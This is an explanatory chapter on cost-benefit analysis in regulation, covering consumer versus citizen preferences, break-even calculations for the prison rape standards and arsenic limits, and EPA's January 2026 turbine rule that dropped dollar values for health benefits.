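In the airport example, analysts counted what each household would pay to use the night flights or would need as compensation for the noise. Those amounts reflect consumer preferences, meaning what people would choose or pay for in their own lives. If the city asked the same households whether it should allow night flights at all, their answers would reflect citizen preferences, meaning what they think the community should do. One person's consumer and citizen preferences can conflict.

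### The ski resort at Mineral King

The philosopher Mark Sagoff noticed such a conflict among his students. In *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources* (2007), a chapter of his book *The Economy of the Earth*, he describes asking them about Mineral King, a nearly wild valley surrounded by Sequoia National Park in California. The US Forest Service had decided to lease it to Walt Disney Enterprises for a $35 million ski resort with room for 14,000 visitors a day and a new 20-mile highway. About six students had visited the valley or thought they would while it was still undeveloped. Many more said they would visit the resort, yet nearly all of them thought the government was wrong to allow it.

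An analyst who added up what the students would pay for a visit would have recommended the resort, even though the students would have voted against it. Disney never built it, and Congress added the valley to the national park in 1978.

Sagoff argues that pricing treats convictions as if they were wants. A want is a fact about a person and needs no justification, but a conviction is a claim about what is right, so other people can ask for reasons and it may be mistaken. Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, recounts Sagoff's comparison of pricing to a court that asks jurors, before they hear any evidence, which verdict they would prefer and how strongly. Sagoff also pointed to surveys in which many people refused to name any price for damage to the environment. He thought these refusals were reasonable answers to an absurd question, whereas economists tend to see them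 as a flaw in the survey or the respondent.

Keat agrees with most of this but thinks people refuse for two different reasons. Someone may feel that no sum of money could replace her enjoyment of a clean river, just as no sum could replace a friendship. Or she may believe that polluting the river is wrong, regardless of who enjoys it. Pricing the river treats a moral judgement as a want only in the second case. Keat also doubts that the conflict is between consumers and citizens. People share a belief in both protecting nature and the benefits of consumption, and they must weigh the two as citizens. A student could support the resort on principle because she thinks ordinary families should be able to afford ski holidays.

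Resources' *Environmental economics not dead but thriving* reports the economist Raymond Kopp's reply to Sagoff that people can have preferences about the state of society, including its ethical features. On this view, an economist can ask the students what they would pay to keep the valley wild and add that to the calculation. This answers the charge that economics has no room for ethical concerns, but not the comparison with the jury, because a juror's willingness to pay for a conviction is no evidence that the defendant is guilty.

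### Three explanations

The students may have been answering questions about different goods. A ski ticket buys a weekend at a resort that will exist whether or not the buyer goes, while a vote against the resort helps keep the valley wild for everyone. A person can consistently want both, and an analyst can fix the problem by asking about the right good.

Another possibility is that people reason differently in each role. In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act out of sympathy if hearing about torture makes you miserable and you help to stop it, because you gain something when it stops. You act out of commitment if hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and act against it. Economists usually infer a person's welfare from her choices, and they can't do that when she chooses out of commitment.

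In *Homo Economicus and Homo Politicus*, Nyborg (2000) turned a similar idea into a formal model in which each person ranks the possible outcomes in two ways. As a consumer, she ranks them by her own well-being, which depends on what she can buy and on the state of the environment. As a citizen, she ranks them by her view of social welfare, which combines everyone's well-being in the way she thinks fair.

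People may also expect that others will contribute only if a common rule requires it. Suppose 1,000 people can each give $10 to a project, and each gift is worth 2 cents to every one of them. Someone who gives alone loses $9.98. If everyone gives, each person gets back $20 and gains $10. A purely selfish person would therefore refuse to donate but vote for a compulsory $10 tax, with the same preferences in both cases. Sen described a version of this problem in the 1960s and called it the isolation paradox.

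These explanations call for different remedies. If the gap arises because people expect others to free-ride, an analyst can ask what they would pay if everyone had to pay. If it arises because people reason differently as consumers and as citizens, better questions will not remove it, and officials have to decide which answer to use.

### Travel time and road safety

Mouter and Chorus (2016), in *Value of Time*, tested how much the wording of a choice matters. They recruited 719 Dutch people who drive to work and assigned each to one of eight versions of a survey. Everyone made 16 choices about whether to save between 2 and 11 minutes per trip at a cost. In the versions with a single payment, the researchers replaced each euro per trip with €100 per taxpayer, which they calculated to be roughly equivalent. The table converts all results to cents per minute saved on each trip.

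| How the time is saved | Who saves time | Who pays | Value of a minute, cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster route | The respondent | Respondent, per trip | 5.0 |
| A wider road | The respondent | Respondent, per trip | 3.2 |
| A wider road | The respondent | Past taxes, per trip | 10.3 |
| A wider road | 100,000 drivers, including the respondent | Past taxes, per trip | 10.8 |
| A wider road | 100,000 drivers, including the respondent | Past taxes, once | 11.1 |
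| A wider road | 100,000 drivers, including the respondent | Respondent's own past taxes, once | 12.8 |
| A wider road | 100,000 other drivers | Past taxes, once | 7.5 |
| A wider road | 100,000 other drivers | Respondent, once | 1.1 |

People valued their time at about €3 an hour when choosing a route and at more than €6 an hour when the government spent taxes on a road. When they had to pay for the government's road out of their own income, the value was about €1.90 an hour. The difference from the route-choice value was not statistically significant. Asking about a public project therefore raised the value only when the money came from taxes.

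Mouter and Chorus found that a euro of cost put respondents off about as much when it came from taxes as when it came from their own income. They concluded that people value time more when the government saves it for them, rather than being careless with tax money. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence that the two valuations of time differ. Their model measures the effect of cost relative to how erratic each group's answers are, so equal effects in two groups need not mean equal care with money. Only the ratio between the effects of time and cost can be safely compared across groups.

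A later Dutch study, *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?* (Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, 2017), extended the comparison to safety. It ran five experiments in which people chose between routes as drivers, or between routes or policies as citizens. As citizens, people gave substantially more weight to safety relative to travel time than they did as drivers. This matters for the VSL because the wage studies and most of the surveys behind it record what people accept for themselves.

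To find out why, Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, in *The consumer-citizen duality*, ran four more experiments, asked people to explain their choices, and identified ten reasons. Five concern how people perceive risk. Drivers thought, for example, that the danger on any one trip was trivial, that they could control it, or that their own risk was below average. The other five concern what governments should do. Some respondents thought the state had a duty of care for the road network, or that it should make all roads safe so that drivers could take the fastest.

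The reasons about perception make the consumer figure less reliable even for someone who thinks only consumer preferences should count. Drivers who underestimate their risk choose routes that understate what they would pay for safety if they knew the facts, just as uninformed workers ask for too little danger pay. The reasons about government duties would still apply even if every driver knew her exact risk.

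### Food safety and eggs

In 2008, 63 percent of Californian voters approved a ban on eggs from hens in battery cages, though those were the best-selling eggs in the state. Alphonce, Alfnes and Sharma (2013), in *Voting or Buying*, looked for a similar gap between voting and buying in restaurants. In 2010 they gave 864 people a free meal at an American university and asked them about food safety. Half said how much extra they would pay at a local restaurant that reduced the chance of illness. The other half said whether they would vote for regulations that achieved the same reduction and raised prices. Both questions presented the cost as a higher meal price, so that dislike of taxes would not affect the answers.

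For a 50 percent cut in risk, buyers would accept a price rise of about 4 percent, and voters about 7.4 percent. A quarter of buyers would pay nothing extra, compared with 11 percent of voters. The question format may explain part of the difference, because buyers picked one price range from a list that included paying nothing, while voters answered yes or no to every range. Neither group offered significantly more for a 75 percent cut than for a 25 percent cut. Surveys of the VSL show the same insensitivity to the size of a risk.

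Alphonce and colleagues also review studies that test the effect of a common rule. Ryan Wiser found in 2007 that people would pay more for renewable energy if everyone had to pay than if payment was voluntary. Stephen Hamilton, David Sunding and David Zilberman found in 2003 that some people who would not pay extra for pesticide-free food still supported a ban on pesticides. Both results fit the free-riding explanation, but they also fit Nyborg's model, in which voters think about everyone's health.

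The gap does not always appear. Female buyers in the restaurant study would accept a price rise about 1.5 percentage points larger than male buyers would, but when asked as voters, men and women gave almost the same answer. Swedish shoppers would pay the same premium for meat free of genetically modified feed regardless of the regulations on such meat.

The pattern can also reverse. In a Swedish survey that Magnus Johannesson, Per-Olov Johansson and Richard O'Conor published in 1996, people said they would pay more for a safety device in their own car than for a public programme that reduced risk by the same amount. They may have distrusted the programme, or taken into account that other people would have to pay for it too.

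### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting pedestrians and killing its own passenger by swerving. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan 2015, published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys that asked Americans how a car should behave in that situation. Each survey had between 182 and 451 participants, who were paid 25 cents each.

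In the first survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved. Most participants thus approved of cars that minimise total deaths.

They were much less willing to own one. The third survey asked people to imagine riding with another person, such as a relative, and to rate how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The median number of points for the self-sacrificing car was 50 when participants judged how moral it was, 50 when they judged how comfortable they would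 be with others having one, and 33 when they decided what to buy.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone is better off if others make the sacrifice. That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because people would then welcome a law that binds everyone, as in the example of the $10 tax. Average support for such a law stayed below the middle of the scale, even when the sacrifice would save ten pedestrians. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. People apparently find it much easier to accept an equally shared cost than a rule that might kill their own child.

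A law requiring self-driving cars to minimise casualties could therefore increase deaths. Suppose the cars prevent 10,000 deaths a year through safer driving, and the law would prevent another 50. If the law put off more than about 0.5 percent of buyers, total deaths would rise. The surveys can't show how many buyers it would really put off, because most participants had never ridden in such a car. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes to such a new issue may change.

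Other researchers have questioned how large the conflict is. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), people who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred to buy the casualty-minimising model, and most people drive alone, since the average car carries fewer than 1.5 people. A car with four passengers would also have to endanger at least four pedestrians before sacrificing the passengers made sense. But a family that buys one car for all its trips may choose it based on the few trips that include the children.

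Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people in a virtual car choose between two lanes with different obstacles. One version involved self-sacrifice. Participants generally spared as many virtual people as they could, much as the survey respondents said a car should. But the participants faced no real danger, and steering a virtual car is closer to judging what is right than to choosing a car for one's family.

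### Objections to citizen preferences

Economists worry that the answers people give as citizens count the same benefit more than once. Many surveys find that much of people's willingness to pay for the environment comes from altruism or moral commitment, Nyborg reports in a discussion paper, and some economists, including Paul Milgrom, doubt that such values belong in a cost-benefit analysis at all.

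Suppose a cleaner river is worth $10 to each of a town's 1,000 residents, or $10,000 in total. A citizen who cares about everyone equally would pay up to $10,000 for it, because the town would gain as much as she lost. If every resident answered this way, the answers would add up to $10 million. But if an analyst asked each resident for the highest tax that everyone should pay, each would say $10, and the total would be correct. The double counting comes from adding up what each person would pay if no one else paid, so a vote on a shared tax avoids it.

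Altruism can still distort a figure like the VSL. The economist Michael Jones-Lee argued in the early 1990s that analysts should include people's concern for others in the figure only if they care solely about others' safety. Someone who cares about her neighbour's overall well-being also cares what he has to pay, and wouldn't want him to spend $90 on a water filter that is worth $76 to him.

Critics also dismiss the answers people give as citizens because those answers commit them to little. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter can support better conditions for hens with almost no effect on what she pays for eggs, while a shopper who picks the better eggs pays more immediately. Mouter and Chorus tested for exaggeration in one case. People asked to pay for a public road from their own income had a reason to overstate what they would pay, since they could hope to get the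 road and avoid the bill, but they gave a lower figure than people choosing a route. That is some evidence against exaggeration, though it doesn't cover the versions in which taxes paid for the road. The same objection applies to consumer surveys, because the restaurant's buyers didn't have to pay the higher price either. The Californian vote, by contrast, changed the law and committed supporters as well as opponents to any rise in the price of eggs.

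The strongest objection is that some people's views would be imposed on others. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about one's own life, from external ones, about what other people should have. He imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If non-swimmers support the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' wishes count for more than the theatregoers' merely because other people approve of swimmers. If non-swimmers support it because they despise theatregoers, their contempt counts in the pool's favour.

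How serious this is depends on who bears the harm. Food poisoning mostly affects the person who eats the meal, so a safety regulation would make the quarter of buyers who want to pay nothing extra pay more for their own good. Battery cages harm hens, and a car that always puts its passengers first may kill pedestrians. In those cases the buyer imposes something on others, and there is no special reason to let her consumer preference decide the matter. An AI developer choosing between user ratings and the advice of a public panel could also ask who bears the harm.

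### Participatory value evaluation

Mouter and other Dutch researchers have developed participatory value evaluation, which asks people for their preferences as citizens within a budget. Each participant sees a list of public projects with their costs and effects, and chooses which ones the government should fund. Participants can also choose none and move the money to next year's budget. In some versions they can recommend a higher tax to pay for more projects, or a lower one.

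Suppose the budget is €100 million. A wider road that saves commuters time costs €60 million, a safer junction €50 million and a noise barrier €40 million. The road and the junction together cost €110 million, so nobody can pick both. A participant who picks the barrier and the junction, rather than the barrier and the road, values a safer junction with €10 million left over more than the wider road. From many such choices, analysts estimate how much weight participants give to travel time, safety and noise, and then rank the projects.

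The method removes income's influence on the inputs. Every participant allocates the same public money, so a household on $160,000 has no more say than one on $40,000. In the airport example, the richer household could outbid the poorer one. Participants also have to give up one project to get another, which leaves them less room to overstate their preferences.

The method can change which projects rank highest. When the transport authority for the Amsterdam region tried it, about 2,500 people chose among 16 projects within a budget of €100 million. Safety and cycling projects ranked higher than in a conventional cost-benefit analysis, and projects for car drivers ranked lower. In spring 2020, about 30,000 people took part in a Dutch exercise on which coronavirus restrictions to relax first, with a limit on extra pressure on hospitals rather than a budget. In both cases, the results were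 advice that officials could choose not to follow.

The organisers still choose the projects, the budget and the description of each effect, and participants may not resemble the wider public. The results are also hard to combine with the VSL, since people are spending the government's money rather than their own. The method only partly meets Sagoff's objection. Participants can write down their reasons, but they decide alone and do not have to defend those reasons to anyone. The analysts' ranking depends on how many people chose each project, regardless of how good their arguments were.

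## Values that are given no number

Many people in the surveys Sagoff cited refused to put a price on environmental damage. Analysts also leave some effects unpriced, usually because they lack evidence. They may describe such an effect in words, calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision, or publish a total that omits it, which in practice treats it as zero.

Clinton's 1993 executive order tells agencies to consider effects that are hard to quantify, so impact assessments usually describe them. But a description doesn't limit how much or how little weight an official can give those effects. EPA treated the unpriced effects of arsenic as large enough to make up for the gap between its rule's costs and its priced benefits, and an administrator who disliked the rule could have treated them as negligible.

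A break-even calculation leaves less room for this. Tightening the arsenic limit from 20 to 10 added $113.6 million a year in costs and, at the midpoint of EPA's range, about $98 million in priced benefits. For the step to break even, its unpriced benefits had to be worth about $16 million a year, which at $6.1 million per death is equivalent to preventing fewer than three deaths. At the bottom of the range they had to be worth $40 million, or nearly seven deaths. Scientists may be able to judge whether arsenic causes that many extra deaths from heart disease even if they cannot say exactly how many it causes.

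### The prison rape standards

In the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003, Congress told the Department of Justice to set national standards for preventing sexual abuse in prisons, jails and other places of detention. Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) puts the cost of full compliance at $468.5 million a year over 15 years. The department estimated that more than 209,400 people had suffered abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008, but it did not try to predict how many cases the standards would prevent. It calculated how many they would have to prevent:

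break-even number of victims = yearly cost ÷ value of preventing one person's abuse

The department valued prevention by adding victims' medical and other costs to an amount for pain and suffering, which it took mainly from jury awards. This compensation method gave a total of about $480,000 for an adult who suffered the most serious kind of abuse. Studies of what society would pay to reduce such crimes gave $310,000. The table's figures use the compensation method, which the department preferred, and are averages across all kinds of abuse.

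| Type of facility | Yearly cost, $ million | Average value per victim | Break-even number of victims | Victims in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | 64.9 | $230,000 | 282 | 89,700 |
| Jails | 163.4 | $238,000 | 686 | 109,200 |
| Juvenile facilities | 131.9 | $496,000 | 266 | 10,600 |
| Lockups | 95.5 | $248,000 | 385 | Unknown |
| Community facilities | 12.8 | $248,000 | 52 | Unknown |
| Total | 468.5 | | 1,671 | |

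Other assumptions about prices and the number of victims raised the total to as many as 2,329. In the facilities with data, the standards would have to reduce the number of victims by about 0.6 percent overall, and by 2.5 percent in juvenile facilities. The department thought it reasonable to expect at least that much. That judgement is much easier to defend than a forecast of the exact reduction.

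The calculation is less useful for lockups, where police hold people after arrest, because nobody knew how many victims there were. The break-even number of 385 is about one for every 36,000 arrests in 2009. The department also calculated a break-even number for each type of facility rather than for each standard, so a weak standard could pass because it was grouped with strong ones. The standard on supervision and staffing in juvenile facilities cost $62.8 million a year, and by the same method it alone would have to prevent about 126 cases.

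Someone who rejects the department's prices can instead calculate what the standards would cost for each person spared. If they prevented 1 percent of cases in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities, that cost would be about $172,000. An official then only has to decide whether sparing one person is worth at least that much, and most people could do that without naming a price.

### Objections to a common scale

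A 2012 article from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that the department should never have made this calculation. The department asked what victims would pay to avoid rape and what they would accept in exchange for it, but a market price assumes consent, and rape is a crime of coercion. The department's analysts assigned values to 17 categories of abuse. They first treated rape without physical force as one-fifth as bad as rape with it, but changed this after public comments. The article adds that the standards would have been the same without these prices.

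In "Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique" (1981), the political scientist Steven Kelman imagined an old man in Nazi Germany deciding whether to speak out against Hitler. Speaking out would cost him his pension and would not weaken the regime. The costs exceed the benefits, but few people would say that speaking out was wrong. Kelman also argued that pricing something can reduce its value, because people value some things partly for not being for sale.

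The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argued that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We use a tool, respect a stranger and love a friend. On her view, a single scale reduces these attitudes to different amounts of one thing, so even an accurate survey could not find the right price for a person's safety. Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, applied similar objections to American regulation in *Priceless* (2004). They wanted officials to consider costs and benefits as a whole, without converting health and nature into dollars, and pointed to successful environmental laws that Congress had passed without dollar totals.

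The usual reply is that any decision to spend or not to spend implies a price. In a Mondaq commentary on EPA's 2026 policy, one lawyer argues that a government, by regulating or not, says whether the result is "worth it", and that it should be explicit. Suppose an agency spends $50 million to prevent 10 deaths on the roads but refuses to spend $50 million to prevent 20 deaths in factories. The first decision implies that preventing a death is worth at least $5 million, and the second that it is worth less than $2.5 million. Moving the money to factories would prevent ten more deaths at no extra cost, whether or not the agency is willing to discuss prices.

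The argument that every decision implies a price is strongest when an agency buys the same kind of benefit in several places from a limited budget, but it shows less than its supporters often claim. A decision implies only an upper or lower limit on the price, and only if the official was weighing the benefit against its cost rather than following a legal duty or running short of funds. Someone who gives up a week's wages to sit with a dying friend has not valued the friend at a week's wages. The argument also doesn't show that wages or surveys give the right price.

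Kelman and Anderson have the better case when one person wrongs another or when the law protects a right. Congress based the 2003 act on Supreme Court rulings that deliberate indifference to a substantial risk of sexual assault violates prisoners' constitutional rights. A prisoner with such a claim does not have to prove that her safety is worth more than a guard's wages. But prisons still have to decide how many guards to hire. Congress forbade standards that would impose "substantial additional costs", a limit the department could apply without putting a price on rape. The department found that full compliance would cost 0.6 percent of the $79.5 billion that prisons and other correctional agencies spent in 2008, and concluded that this was within the limit. It could then compare guards, cameras and training by how many cases each would prevent per dollar.

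Unpriced goods have some protection when a decision rests on a right, a legal standard or a budget, but not when officials decide by comparing dollar totals.

### EPA's turbine rule of January 2026

Gas turbines, which generate electricity and drive pipeline compressors, emit nitrogen oxides that form ozone and fine particles. In November 2024 EPA estimated that its proposed limits for new turbines would bring health benefits worth between $107 million and $505 million. The final rule of 15 January 2026 has much weaker limits and no dollar estimate of health benefits.

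In its *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), EPA explained why it thought its old figures suggested too much certainty. It listed uncertainties about how many people die at a given level of pollution, how to value those deaths and how to discount them. It also criticised its own shortcut of multiplying each ton of pollution by an average national benefit, because a ton does more harm near a city than far from one. As the air gets cleaner, more of the remaining exposure is below the national standards, where EPA considers the health effects less certain. The agency promised to keep estimating emissions in tons and to seek outside review of any new method.

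The criticism of the shortcut is fair. EPA's analysts used national averages in 2024 partly because they did not know where companies would build the turbines. But as the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups argue in a petition for reconsideration, the analysts had already dealt with this uncertainty by explaining it and publishing a range. They had also tested averages from three industries. In 2024 EPA's Science Advisory Board called the agency's methods for valuing these health effects "scientifically robust and appropriate for regulatory analyses".

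The petitioners also point out that costs are uncertain. They cite a study from 2000 which found that regulators had overestimated costs for half of the rules examined and underestimated them for only three. EPA's treatment of its own cost figures supports their complaint. The final rule loosens the limit for some large, efficient turbines, and EPA did not know how many of these companies would build. It assumed two to four every five years and published a range for the net savings, $6.0 million to $27.5 million at a 7 percent discount rate. The top of that range is 4.6 times the bottom, about the same ratio as the 4.7 for the health benefits EPA had estimated in 2024. Yet EPA dropped the range for health and defined the rule's "net benefits" as the net savings alone.

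### When uncertainty removes only the benefits

Greater uncertainty does not by itself reduce a benefit's expected value. A benefit equally likely to be worth $100 million or $500 million has an expected value of $300 million, and so does a less certain one equally likely to be worth nothing or $600 million. Zero would be the right figure only if analysts were confident that the effect did not exist, but EPA says in the same rule that studies link fine particles to premature death.

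When the only doubt is whether a benefit is smaller than estimated, the estimate should be lower. Suppose half of the benefit comes from people who already breathe air that meets the national standard, and there is a 50 percent chance that cleaner air does not help them. The expected benefit then falls by a quarter. The Science Advisory Board found that the evidence did not contradict a straight-line relationship between low levels of fine particles and deaths. It also found limited evidence that the harm per unit might be larger at low levels, and limited evidence that it might disappear there.

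EPA could have used a break-even calculation here. At the upper end of its estimates, the final rule would save $87.0 million at a 3 percent discount rate and add about 220 tons of nitrogen oxides by 2032, compared with the previous standards from 2006. The harm would cancel the savings only if each ton did about $395,000 of damage. The 2024 estimates imply roughly $12,000 to $57,000 a ton, so the final rule would have passed easily against the old standards, even at EPA's former values.

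The old values matter more when the final rule is compared with the 2024 proposal, which would have cut emissions by about 8,800 tons by 2032. By choosing weaker limits, EPA gave up nearly all of that reduction and the health benefits that went with it. The stricter limits might still have cost too much, since EPA also raised its estimate of the cost of the main control equipment, an increase the petitioners dispute. But the final rule gives no dollar value for health, so readers cannot compare the cost of the stricter limits with their health benefits.

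EPA also had to compare one pollutant with another. The strongest controls inject ammonia, and some of it escapes. In 2032 the final rule would lead to 178 fewer tons of ammonia than the proposal, but at least 2,363 more tons of nitrogen oxides. EPA said that extra emissions such as ammonia were part of the reason it decided against the stronger controls for small and medium turbines. In 2024 it had put a dollar value on the harm from both pollutants and found that the controls did more good than harm. Without those dollar values, EPA still weighed the two pollutants against each other, but readers could not see how much weight it gave to each.

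For larger rules, leaving out health benefits can reverse the result. McCabe cites EPA's 2024 carbon standards for power plants, which the agency expected to cost industry $0.98 billion a year and bring $6.3 billion in annual health benefits. Since OMB has also told agencies to stop pricing greenhouse gases in most cases, an analysis of the same standards today could show little except their costs. AI developers could make a similar error if they left a harm out of a safety specification because they could not estimate its probability.

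### The legal dispute and later rules

The longer legal commentary on Mondaq, which plays down the change, points out that Congress told EPA to base the turbine limits on the best proven technology, taking its cost into account. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that this did not require a quantified cost-benefit analysis, and noted how hard the benefits would be to measure. EPA's 2024 proposal also said that its review of costs did not compare them with monetised benefits. So the commentary is right that EPA did not put a zero for health into a legal formula. The petitioners reply that the law still requires EPA to consider how much pollution a standard would prevent, and that the health estimates could have led it to choose stronger controls.

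The petitioners also cite two legal precedents against treating uncertain benefits as zero. In a 2008 case about fuel economy, another appeals court ruled that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero", although estimates varied. The regulator in that case had put dollar values on other uncertain effects, such as noise and congestion. The Clean Air Act forbids EPA to assume a value of zero without specific data when it reports to Congress on the act's overall benefits. The petitioners admit that this provision does not apply to turbine limits.

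Their procedural complaint is that EPA never proposed the change, so nobody could comment on it. EPA announced it in a few paragraphs of the final rule and did not mention its own guidelines for economic analysis, which run to more than 400 pages. The agency could answer that the dollar values never determined the limits, so the lack of notice did not affect the outcome. That answer would make it harder for EPA to explain why the public needed protection from those values.

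On 16 March 2026 six groups asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. They object, in NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*, that EPA counted what pollution controls would cost industry but not what cleaner air would save. Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry is also challenging the rule.

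The practice appears to have spread to other rules. In February EPA weakened its limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The American Lung Association's *Mercury and Air Toxics Update Repeal Petition for Reconsideration* objects to the agency's "unnoticed refusal to quantify and consider health benefits" in that decision too. Health and environmental groups sued over the decision on 30 March.

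EPA has meanwhile argued that regulators should pay more attention to costs. In November 2025 it asked the same appeals court to strike down the Biden administration's 2024 standard for fine particles, arguing in part that the agency had failed to consider costs in setting it, Utility Dive reports. The judges unanimously refused on 26 June 2026. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the request as an attempt to avoid the normal process for repealing a rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Chamber v. EPA*, a petition to the Supreme Court, that EPA may consider costs when it decides whether to revise such a standard ahead of schedule. If the Court agrees and EPA's policy of January 2026 is still in force, the agency could weigh industry's costs in dollars against health benefits to which it assigns no dollar value.

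## Who runs the calculation and who can challenge it

EPA dropped its dollar values for health from the final turbine rule, after public comment had closed. Officials, companies and judges can change a calculation or have it thrown out, but they act at different stages, and outsiders can see some stages much better than others.

### From draft to lawsuit

| Stage | Who can change the numbers | What outsiders can see |
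|---|---|---|
| Agency drafts a proposal | Economists and contractors, who choose the data and models, and appointed officials, who choose which options to compare | Very little |
| OIRA reviews the draft | OIRA staff, other departments and White House offices | Dates, a log of outside meetings and, after publication, the documents exchanged |
| Agency publishes the proposal | Nobody directly, but anyone can send comments or a rival study | The analysis and the comments |
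| Agency revises the rule and OIRA reviews it again | The same officials as before | The agency's replies to comments |
| Opponents sue | Judges can reject the analysis but do not substitute their own figures | Court filings and the ruling |

OIRA reviews only rules that it considers significant, normally within 90 days. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) reports that OMB, OIRA's parent office, reviewed 600 rules in 2006, taking 56 days on average, and accepted 69 percent with changes and 27 percent as they stood. These counts don't show whether a reviewer altered an estimate of benefits or an agency corrected its own draft. Independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission stayed outside this review until President Trump brought them in by executive order in February 2025.

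Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, points out in a Cato Institute article that OIRA both checks whether agencies base their rules on sound analysis and controls those agencies on the president's behalf. These jobs conflict when the president wants a rule that the analysis doesn't support. OMB can also suggest figures to agencies, as the head of EPA indicated it had done with the lower value for people over 70.

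### The charge of technocracy

Critics can point to the 37 percent discount, a moral choice that EPA put in a technical addendum. Most of the older people affected by the discount would never have read the addendum.

Organised industries can also afford to contest the models. Rena Steinzor and colleagues at the Center for Progressive Reform found that about 65 percent of the people who attended OIRA's meetings with outsiders between 2001 and 2011 represented regulated industries, and about 12 percent represented public interest groups. OIRA meets anyone who asks, so the imbalance reflects which groups have the staff to request meetings. The centre's *The Cost-Benefit Boomerang* also accuses industry lawyers and lobbyists of promoting cost-benefit analysis because they expected it to undercount health benefits, which are harder to price than compliance costs.

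Much of OIRA's review happens out of public view. Once a rule was published, President Clinton's order required OIRA to release the documents it had exchanged with the agency. But in 2003 Congress's auditors reported that OIRA could have its greatest influence in informal talks before an agency formally submits a draft, and that OIRA did not think it had to disclose those talks.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *To Democratize Regulation, Reform Regulatory Analysis* cites polls in which likely voters disapproved of the premise and techniques of cost-benefit analysis. The centre ran those polls with Data for Progress, a polling group. Answers to a question about putting a price on lives depend heavily on how the pollster explains it.

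### The defence

Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, argued in *Risk and Reason* (2002) that people fear vivid and recent dangers too much and overlook ordinary ones. Politicians respond to those fears, and cost-benefit analysis makes them consider how many people a danger harms. It also requires companies and campaign groups that want a rule to show what it would achieve.

In *Retaking Rationality* (2008), Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore argued that environmental groups had rejected cost-benefit analysis on principle and so left industry to shape its conventions, such as the age discount. They thought that a fair calculation would often support stricter rules, and that environmentalists could win more by exposing flawed calculations than by rejecting the method. They also wanted OIRA to examine cases where agencies had failed to issue a worthwhile rule.

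The removal of lead from American petrol is Hahn and Tetlock's best kind of example of analysis changing a decision. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to scrap the rule limiting lead. Christopher DeMuth, the OMB official in charge of reviewing it, recalled that "a very fine piece of analysis persuaded everyone" that leaded petrol did far more harm than they had thought. Hahn and Tetlock report that refiners would pay less than $2 billion over four years, in 1983 dollars. Over the same period, lower blood pressure in adults was worth more than $18 billion, avoided medical care and remedial teaching for children almost $2 billion, and reduced car maintenance about $3 billion. Even without the blood pressure estimate, the benefits exceeded the costs by almost $4 billion. The administration adopted a tighter limit than the one it had inherited. In the analysts' model, letting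 refiners save credits for early reductions cut costs by another $200 million.

Few rules have benefits that large and that easy to price. The defence also assumes that someone outside government can check the numbers. Revesz helped make this possible by founding an institute at New York University that comments on agencies' analyses and takes part in lawsuits, but people without such an ally still depend on officials to count their interests.

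In a 2013 article about his time at OIRA, Sunstein wrote that his staff spent most of their time on concerns raised by other departments and that costs and benefits were not usually the main issue. His account weakens both the charge that economists run the process and his own earlier argument that calculation disciplines it. Lisa Heinzerling, who worked at EPA in some of the same years, replied that OIRA had in practice decided which rules EPA could issue.

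### What the law says about costs

Presidents write into their orders on regulatory review that nobody can enforce them in court, so a citizen cannot sue an agency merely for ignoring Clinton's order. Opponents of a rule have to show that the agency broke a statute or acted unreasonably, and whether and how costs count depends on the statute's wording.

| Law | Key words | What courts have held |
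|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, national air quality limits | "requisite to protect the public health" | EPA may not consider costs when setting the limits |
| Clean Water Act, cooling water at power plants | "best technology available" | EPA may compare costs with benefits |
| Clean Air Act, toxic emissions from power plants | "appropriate and necessary" | EPA must consider costs, but may choose how |
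| Toxic Substances Control Act, before 2016 | "least burdensome requirements" | EPA had to estimate the costs and benefits of milder options before banning a product |
| Securities laws | "efficiency, competition, and capital formation" | The SEC must assess a rule's economic effects |

The first case began when EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997. Companies and three states argued that a very strict limit could damage health by closing industries and impoverishing workers. In the Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), Justice Scalia called this "unquestionably true" but held that Congress had known this and addressed it elsewhere in the act, for example by allowing EPA to extend deadlines for essential plants. Since Congress had mentioned costs in many other parts of the act, the Court refused to infer that EPA could consider them when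 setting these limits.

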